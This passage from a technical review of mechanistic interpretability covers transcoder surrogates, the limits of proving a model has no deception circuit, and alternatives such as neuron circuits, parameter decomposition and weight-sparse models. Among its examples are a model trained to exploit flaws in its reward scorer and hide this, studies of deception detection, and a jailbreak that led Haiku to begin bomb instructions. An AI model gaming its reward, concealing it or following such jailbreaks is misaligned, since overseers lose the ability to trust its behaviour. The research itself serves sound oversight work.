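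Experimenters also choose how much to change a feature. Switching it off means setting $a'=0$. Ameisen and colleagues often set $a'=-a$, which is twice as large a change, and for one group of features in an acronym example they needed $a'=-5a$, six times as large, to see an effect on the answer. They suspect they need these larger changes because their experiments capture only part of each mechanism. A large change can also push the model into states it never normally reaches.

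Even a moderate change can succeed for the wrong reason. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues, which two numbers are enough to reproduce. Let $c$ be 1 or −1 depending on some concept, but have no effect on the output. Let $d$ affect the output, but always be 0 in normal use. A researcher believes that the direction $(1,1)$ represents the concept, and copies the activity along it from a run with $(c,d)=(1,0)$ into a run with $(-1,0)$. The result is

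$$(-1,0)+(1,1)=(0,1).$$

Now $d$ is 1 and the output changes, but through a route that the model never uses by itself. The test therefore doesn't confirm that the model uses this direction, although it seems to.

More specific predictions make this kind of accident less likely. According to the graph for the rhyming couplet, Claude chooses "rabbit" at the line break before the second line. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature at different tokens in turn. This affected the final word only when they did it at the line break. A change that merely disrupted the model would probably have affected the final word from other positions too.

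A test can also fail to support a true claim. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* found that switching off a single feature had no effect in most cases, because other features could take over. A researcher who sees no effect can't tell whether the model doesn't use the feature or has others that can replace it.

### When the surrogate contains no such mechanism

Suppose that researchers find a circuit for deception in a surrogate. They can argue as follows that the original has one too:

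1. The surrogate contains a circuit made of particular features.
2. If the original works the same way, changing those features in it will have particular effects.
3. Those effects occur, and they would be unlikely otherwise.
4. So the original probably has the circuit.

Now suppose that they find none. The corresponding argument is:

1. The researchers found no circuit for deception in the surrogate.
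2. If the surrogate had one, they would have found it.
3. If the original had one, the surrogate would have it too.
4. So the original has none.

Researchers don't need a good surrogate to show that something is present in the original model, because even a poor one can suggest a true hypothesis that they can then test on the original. To show that something is absent, they need a thorough search and a surrogate that covers everything relevant. They can't replace these assumptions with an experiment on the original, because they have no feature to change.

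Searching for features by label can easily miss relevant ones. In *The Secret Agenda* (2025), language models lied in a game, but features automatically labelled with terms such as "deception and manipulation" stayed inactive in most examples. Only a feature labelled as secrecy in interactions was reliably active. The inactive features may respond to text about deception rather than to the act of deceiving. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) reports more success, with ten connected features. Steering two of them together, "secrets/confidentiality" and "obscuring information", had significantly stronger effects than steering other pairs. This is evidence for one mechanism, but it doesn't rule out others.

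The assumption that the surrogate covers everything is also doubtful. Fixed attention, error nodes and skipped steps can keep a mechanism out of a graph. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that researchers may have chosen the wrong layer, number of features, sparsity penalty or training data. Even when a surrogate has a general feature for deception, that feature may stay off in some cases because a narrower one represents them, such as a "fraud" feature for lies about money. An inactive feature therefore doesn't mean that the information is absent.

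How much a failed search should change our minds depends on the chance $s$ that it would have found a circuit if one existed. If the probability of a circuit was $p$ before the search, and the search never finds circuits that aren't there, the probability afterwards is

$$\frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s)+(1-p)}.$$

With $p=10\%$, the probability falls to 1.1% if $s=90\%$, but only to 7.7% if $s=25\%$. The lower value of $s$ matches the share of prompts that gave satisfying insight, though that share isn't an estimate of $s$. Lindsey and colleagues similarly write that finding no problem would provide only "a very modest update" against the hypothesis that a model is dangerous. Šekrst and Geld worry that regulators may treat a missing explanation as exoneration.

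### Can a failed search be made more informative?

Partial coverage might still limit how much a surrogate can miss. If features account for 62% of the influence on an answer, mechanisms that work through error nodes account for at most 38%. But even a small share can reverse the answer. If the logits for "yes" and "no" differ by 0.2, a hidden contribution of 0.3 is enough, even if it is tiny compared with the other contributions. The limit also leaves out effects on attention, assumes that the features describe the rest correctly, and applies only to the prompts tested. A stricter approach is to disable everything outside the known circuit, as Marks and colleagues did. If the behaviour survived completely, no other mechanism would be needed to produce it on those inputs, but a faithfulness of 0.21 means that much of it could depend on one.

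Several surrogates can find more circuits than a single surrogate can, but only if they have different blind spots. If four surrogates each have an independent 25% chance of revealing a circuit, all four miss it 32% of the time. But if half of all possible circuits are invisible to every surrogate, perhaps because they work through attention, and each surrogate has an independent 50% chance of revealing any other circuit, each still has a 25% chance overall, but all four miss the circuit 53% of the time. Adding more surrogates cannot bring this below 50%. Agreement among transcoders with the same design and training data is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among different methods.

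One such method doesn't require anyone to name a feature. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes simple classifiers that detect deception from the internal state of Gemma 2 27B, or from a sparse autoencoder's description of that state. The two kinds of classifier did about equally well at the one layer where they were compared. The autoencoder had apparently kept most of the relevant information, so the silent features in *The Secret Agenda* may reflect bad labels more than missing information. However, these classifiers need known examples of deception and can rely on information that the model never uses.

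Researchers can also plant a mechanism and see whether their method finds it. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to keep quiet about this. A feature for these flaws was active in all 100 short chats, but in only one of the same 100 messages without the chat format. Suppressing this and related features cut the probability of one odd habit, adding a verse about the task after a poem, from about 48% to 12%. This shows that the method can find a hidden goal, but the researchers knew what the goal was, and the transcoder's training text described the flaws. To estimate $s$ for an audit, they would need many planted goals and searchers who didn't know what to look for.

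Narrow claims of absence are easier to test. One prompt tricked Haiku into spelling "BOMB" from the first letters of other words, and Haiku began to explain how to make one before it refused. The graph suggested that Haiku hadn't yet recognized a request to make a bomb when it wrote the word. Lindsey and colleagues switched on a "make a bomb" feature at that point, and at ten times the strength it later had, it could make Haiku refuse at once. More general features for the word "bomb" never made refusal the most likely response, at any strength they tried. These results support the claim that Haiku lacked recognition of the request, specifically, when it wrote the word.

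The claim that a model has no circuit for deception covers every prompt and every form of deception, so adding a single feature cannot test it. Barez and colleagues recommend that anyone who wants to guarantee the absence of harmful behaviour pursue a complete understanding of the model. So far, the results of that research come mainly from small, controlled settings.

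## Can the surrogate be made exact, or avoided?

Most of the gaps described so far exist because people read a surrogate instead of the model that runs. Researchers have tried to close them by tracing circuits through the original model's neurons, by rewriting its weights without approximation, by training models that are readable from the start, and by proving limits on the error. Each of these approaches tends to reintroduce some kind of surrogate at a later step.

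### Circuits made of neurons

Using neurons requires no extra training and introduces no reconstruction error as long as researchers keep all of them. Arora and colleagues got near-perfect faithfulness with about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, although the usual objection to neuron circuits is that they are enormous. In the same kind of test on Gemma 2 2B, Marks and colleagues needed around 50,000 neurons to explain half of the model's preference for the right verb.

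One of the two changes that account for the difference was switching from the MLP's outputs to its neurons' activations, which made circuits about 100 times smaller. An MLP first computes these activations, then mixes them through a matrix to produce its output. Each activation passes through its own nonlinear function, whereas the coordinates of the output, which earlier comparisons used, are fairly arbitrary directions.

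The other change was a better way to find the neurons that matter, by computing derivatives through a frozen linear map much like Golden's. This map is a surrogate, but it is used only to identify candidate neurons to keep, and faithfulness is measured on the original model.

Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas question on the chat version of Llama. From the 257 neurons that an automatic search found, they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted these into six groups like those of Lindsey and colleagues. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, Llama named the capitals of other states. Changing any group except "state" changed its top answer. These results support the two-step account without a transcoder, though in a different model.

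The group names are still imprecise. The "Dallas" group includes a neuron that responds mainly to Houston, and the "say Austin" group includes one for words ending in "un". The researchers also chose the strength of each intervention from a wide range, which gave each group several chances to have the expected effect.

Neuron circuits are harder to read than feature circuits. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete neuron circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. The number of connections is a bigger problem, since preserving just over 80% of the verb preference took about 100,000 of them. Keeping only 10 to 100 neurons per token brings back error nodes, and Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the resulting graphs had lower replacement scores than graphs built with Gemma Scope transcoders.

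Neurons also lose fine-grained concepts such as bigrams, which many transcoder features detect. On a standard set of 113 classification tasks, however, neurons matched or beat the features of all eight transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski tried. A classifier can apparently recognize many concepts from neurons that don't individually stand for them. On an automated test of interpretability, neurons scored about as well as transcoder features when the test used only their strongest activations, but clearly worse when it included weaker ones. (The loss may be smaller in mixture-of-experts models, which have many more neurons. In one version of Gemma 4, neurons matched about 20% of bigrams, compared with almost none in a dense model.)

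### Weights as an exact sum

A model may also spread one step of a computation over several neurons or attention heads, in which case single neurons are the wrong units. Parameter decomposition looks for units in the weights instead. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, tested a version of it on toy models. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, then decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They write each weight matrix as

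$$W=\sum_c u_c v_c^\top+\Delta.$$

Each part reads the input along one direction, $v_c$, and writes along another, $u_c$. The matrix $\Delta$ is the remainder that the parts don't capture. Including it makes the sum exact, just as error nodes make a local replacement model exact.

An exact sum barely constrains the parts. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by 3, and someone splits this weight into 3, 3 and −3, claiming that the layer uses the first part when the input is 1, the second when the input is 2, and the third never. The parts add up to 3, and the claimed part gives the right output on its own for each input, but the account is invented. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the same trick for a whole network, with a separate part for every training example and one unused part that corrects the total.

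To rule this out, they require that the unused parts make no difference. For each input, a second network gives every part an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies each part by a number between $g_c$ and 1, and penalizes any KL divergence between the resulting output and the original's. Some of these multipliers are random, and others come from an adversary, an algorithm that searches for the most damaging combination. A part with zero importance can be fully on, partly on or off. In the example, leaving the second part on when the input is 1 gives 6 instead of 3, so the invented account fails.

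The finished decomposition had about 10,000 parts in use, of which 205 mattered for a typical token. With all parts on and $\Delta$ left out, the model's prediction loss was 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original. With only the important parts on, the loss rose to between 2.94 and 3.02, a level the original had reached after only 8% to 12% of its training. The sum is exact only for the full set of parts, so an explanation that uses about 2% of them is still approximate.

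The adversary also did a lot of damage, although it could change only the parts marked as unimportant:

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 80 | 3.8 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring complete robustness would be too strict. An adversary can combine many tiny effects that would hardly ever occur together in practice, and requiring resistance to this could rule out short descriptions that are good enough. That seems reasonable, but they haven't settled how much robustness is enough, so the main test of whether the parts are right has no set threshold for passing.

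Robustness also makes explanations longer. After the text "< u , v", the model predicts ">". A graph of 14 parts could produce this prediction with all other parts turned off, but it failed completely against the adversary. For the same prediction two tokens earlier, a graph chosen to withstand an adversary had 162 parts.

The method avoids some of the problems of transcoders. When Bushnaq and colleagues gave it eight times as much capacity, the number of parts in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a slightly different count), while larger transcoders used nearly all their extra features. The method also covers attention, so it can show mechanisms that graphs with fixed attention can't. For example, one part of the query weights and one part of the key weights together make several heads attend to recent tokens, and removing their interaction eliminated this attention in all of those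 heads.

Editing the weights is another way to test an explanation. Bushnaq and colleagues changed the output of a single part of the model so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. The edit worked, which supports their interpretation of that part, but they chose this task because a few parts seemed specialized for it. Conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples had fewer side effects than the edit.

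### Bilinear layers

In a bilinear MLP, researchers can rewrite the nonlinear step exactly as well. Its neurons multiply two readings of the input, like those in Gemma and Llama, but without the ReLU-like function. Each output is therefore a sum of products:

$$y_k=\sum_i d_{ki}\,(w_i\cdot x)(v_i\cdot x)=x^\top B_k\,x=\sum_j\lambda_j\,(q_j\cdot x)^2.$$

Here $w_i$ and $v_i$ are the two input directions of neuron $i$, and $d_{ki}$ is its weight on output $k$. These weights determine the symmetric matrix $B_k$, which has eigenvalues $\lambda_j$ and eigenvectors $q_j$. The result holds for every input and requires no training data, so no input is out of distribution for it.

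It still doesn't pick out one set of parts. Multiplication of two numbers, for example, has at least two exact versions as a sum of squares:

$$x_1x_2=\tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2-\tfrac14(x_1-x_2)^2=\tfrac12(x_1+x_2)^2-\tfrac12x_1^2-\tfrac12x_2^2.$$

For inputs 2 and 3, the first version gives 6.25 − 0.25 and the second gives 12.5 − 2 − 4.5, both equal to 6. The eigenvectors correspond to the first version, but only because eigenvectors are at right angles to each other. Both versions respond identically to every change in the inputs, so they predict the layer equally well. The choice between them matters once someone names the squares as features or asks what would happen if one were removed.

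Depth is also an obstacle, because each bilinear layer can double the degree of the polynomial. Twenty layers could produce a degree of about a million, even without attention and normalization. Most language models aren't bilinear, so a bilinear version of one would be another surrogate.

### Training for readability

Rudin proposed building interpretable models from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this with small transformers that complete Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained, so each neuron had only a few connections. According to *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, the advantage is that the interactions are certain to be sparse, with no stray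 weights caused by interference between concepts.

Gao and colleagues chose 20 simple tasks and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each one with the rest of the model fixed at its average activations. The circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary, dense models with the same overall loss. The circuit for closing a string with the right quotation mark has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another encodes whether it is single or double. An attention head finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

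Their circuit for nested lists passed a harder test, correctly predicting a mistake on inputs unlike those used to find the circuit. The model has to decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. According to the circuit, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over the whole text, so a very long list should dilute the signal. The full model did fail on long nested lists, and so did dense models of similar ability.

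But a pruned circuit is a surrogate for the sparse model. The search selects for circuits that do the task, whether or not the full model does it the same way. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that holding everything outside the circuit at its average is an imperfect test of faithfulness. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* reproduces their main results but also presents evidence that the circuits don't match the model's true computations.

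Even the sparse models are only partly interpretable. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes an automated search for the meaning of single weights. The search found a meaning for up to 20–30% of the influential nonzero weights in sparse models, compared with 0–3% in dense ones.

Gao and colleagues estimate that the models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability, and don't expect them to ever match the best models. Deleting weights from a finished model takes much less compute, but it may not help. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that deleting weights divided those of a vision model into clearer modules without making its circuits any smaller.

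### Bridges to dense models

Because companies will keep using dense models, Gao and colleagues also tried to connect a sparse model to an existing dense one. A "bridge" before every attention layer and MLP translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back. They trained the bridges and the sparse model together, both to translate accurately and to reproduce the dense model's output when a run switched from one model to the other partway through.

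They then changed a signal in the sparse model, translated the change, and applied it to the dense model. Changing the signal for a double quotation mark to the one for a single mark made the dense model much more likely to write a single mark. Changing a signal for lines that should end in a colon had the expected effect, but a weaker one.

These interventions were on the original model, but there were only two, both on hand-picked signals in a four-layer model. A bridged model is still a surrogate, though it should be more faithful than a student trained only on outputs, because training compares it with the original at every layer.

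### A test with known neurons

Readable models can also supply known answers for checking methods meant for unreadable models. *Sparse Transformer* does this with a five-layer model trained on children's stories. Its weights are dense, but only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP can be active at a time. The neurons scored 0.866 on an automated interpretability test, compared with 0.605 for neurons in a dense model with the same loss and 0.5 for guessing.

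In the experiment, a transcoder and a sparse autoencoder were trained on one layer. Each had 8,192 features, with 8 active at a time, so the transcoder could in principle have copied the MLP exactly.

| | Transcoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Normalized reconstruction error | 0.01 | 0.038 |
| Similarity to the neurons' output directions | 0.709 | 0.465 |
| Similarity to the neurons' input directions | 0.564 | – |

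The similarities are cosines between each neuron and its closest feature, averaged over all neurons. A random set of 8,192 directions would score about 0.24. The transcoder also did better with other numbers of active features and with two other ways of enforcing sparsity. *Sparse Transformer* attributes this advantage to the transcoder having to reproduce a computation rather than only describe its result.

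The transcoder's own scores are less encouraging. It had an error of only 1% and was free to find the exact solution, yet its features matched the true neurons only roughly. This is direct evidence, in a model trained on real text, that output fidelity can be much higher than mechanistic faithfulness. (The average counts rare neurons as much as common ones, though, so the worst matches may be with neurons that seldom matter.)

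Knowing the true neurons doesn't settle which circuit the model uses, either. Across 16 prompts, a median of 12 neurons was enough to give the expected next word at least 95% of its original probability. For "She brushed her hair and looked in the", three neurons were enough to produce "mirror". But removing those three from the full model left about 90% of the word's probability, so the model must have other ways of producing it.

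This kind of sparsity seems to require far fewer resources than sparse weights. Reducing the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 required an MLP about 2.3 times as wide to reach the same loss. Nobody has shown that this holds for large models.

### Proofs from explanations

*Compact proofs* keep the original model unchanged and use an explanation to prove something about it. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), a program called a verifier takes the model's weights $\theta$ and an explanation $E$, and calculates a number $V$ that can't exceed the model's true accuracy:

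$$V(\theta,E)\le\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[\text{the model answers } x \text{ correctly}\big].$$

The guarantee applies to the original model, on inputs from a stated distribution $D$. A wrong explanation can make the guarantee useless, such as an accuracy of at least 0%, but it can't make it false. The tightness of the bound therefore measures how good the explanation is.

The experiments used one-layer transformers without MLPs, trained to find the largest number in a list. Running the model on every list would give its exact accuracy, but this quickly becomes impossible as the lists get longer. With 64 possible numbers, there are about 17 million lists of four and $10^{18}$ lists of ten.

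An explanation can replace most of these checks. Suppose the model attends mainly to the largest number and copies it. If that number's attention score is at least $\gamma$ higher than any other in a list of $n$, its share of the attention is at least

$$a=\frac{1}{1+(n-1)e^{-\gamma}}.$$

Suppose also that copying the largest number favours the right answer by at least $c$, and that copying any other favours a wrong answer by at most $w$. Then the model must be right whenever $ac>(1-a)w$. With $\gamma=3$ and $c=w=1$, $a$ is 0.87 for lists of four, so the proof succeeds. For lists of 40, $a$ is only 0.34 and the proof fails. The model might still be right, but a worst-case proof must cover the case where the other 39 numbers all favour the same wrong answer.

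Larger networks make this problem worse. An explanation can account for the pattern in a weight matrix, but it leaves a remainder with no obvious pattern. A worst-case proof has to assume that the remainders in different matrices combine as badly as possible, which *Compact Proofs* identifies as a key obstacle. Worst-case bounds can grow quickly with the number of layers. With the same values as before, the bound on the error of replacement models rises from 0.57 for 20 layers to about 205 for 80. *Compact Proofs* suggests settling for estimates of what typically happens, which would be tighter but no longer guaranteed.

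According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a verifier can use mechanistic explanations from any method. In principle, that includes circuits found with a transcoder. But someone must first define a correct answer for every input. This is easy when the task is to find the largest number in a list, but nobody has such a definition for deception.

A certificate could instead limit the difference between a model and a circuit that stands in for it. Suppose their outputs differ by $\delta$ on one input, and that changing the input by some distance changes their outputs by at most $K_M$ and $K_C$ times that distance. On any input within a distance $r$, they then differ by at most

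$$\delta+(K_M+K_C)\,r.$$

If $\delta$ is 0 and both constants are 100, the outputs can differ by up to 0.2 at a distance of 0.001. The constants that people can prove are usually products of per-layer constants, so for a deep model the guarantee may cover only a tiny region around a prompt's vectors. A region that small will normally contain no other real prompt.

Random sampling gives a weaker guarantee, but it also works for large models. If a model and a circuit give the same answer on 3,000 randomly drawn prompts, we can be 95% confident that they disagree on fewer than 0.1% of prompts from the same source. The same calculation applies when researchers make matching interventions on the model and the circuit, if they draw the interventions at random from a stated list.
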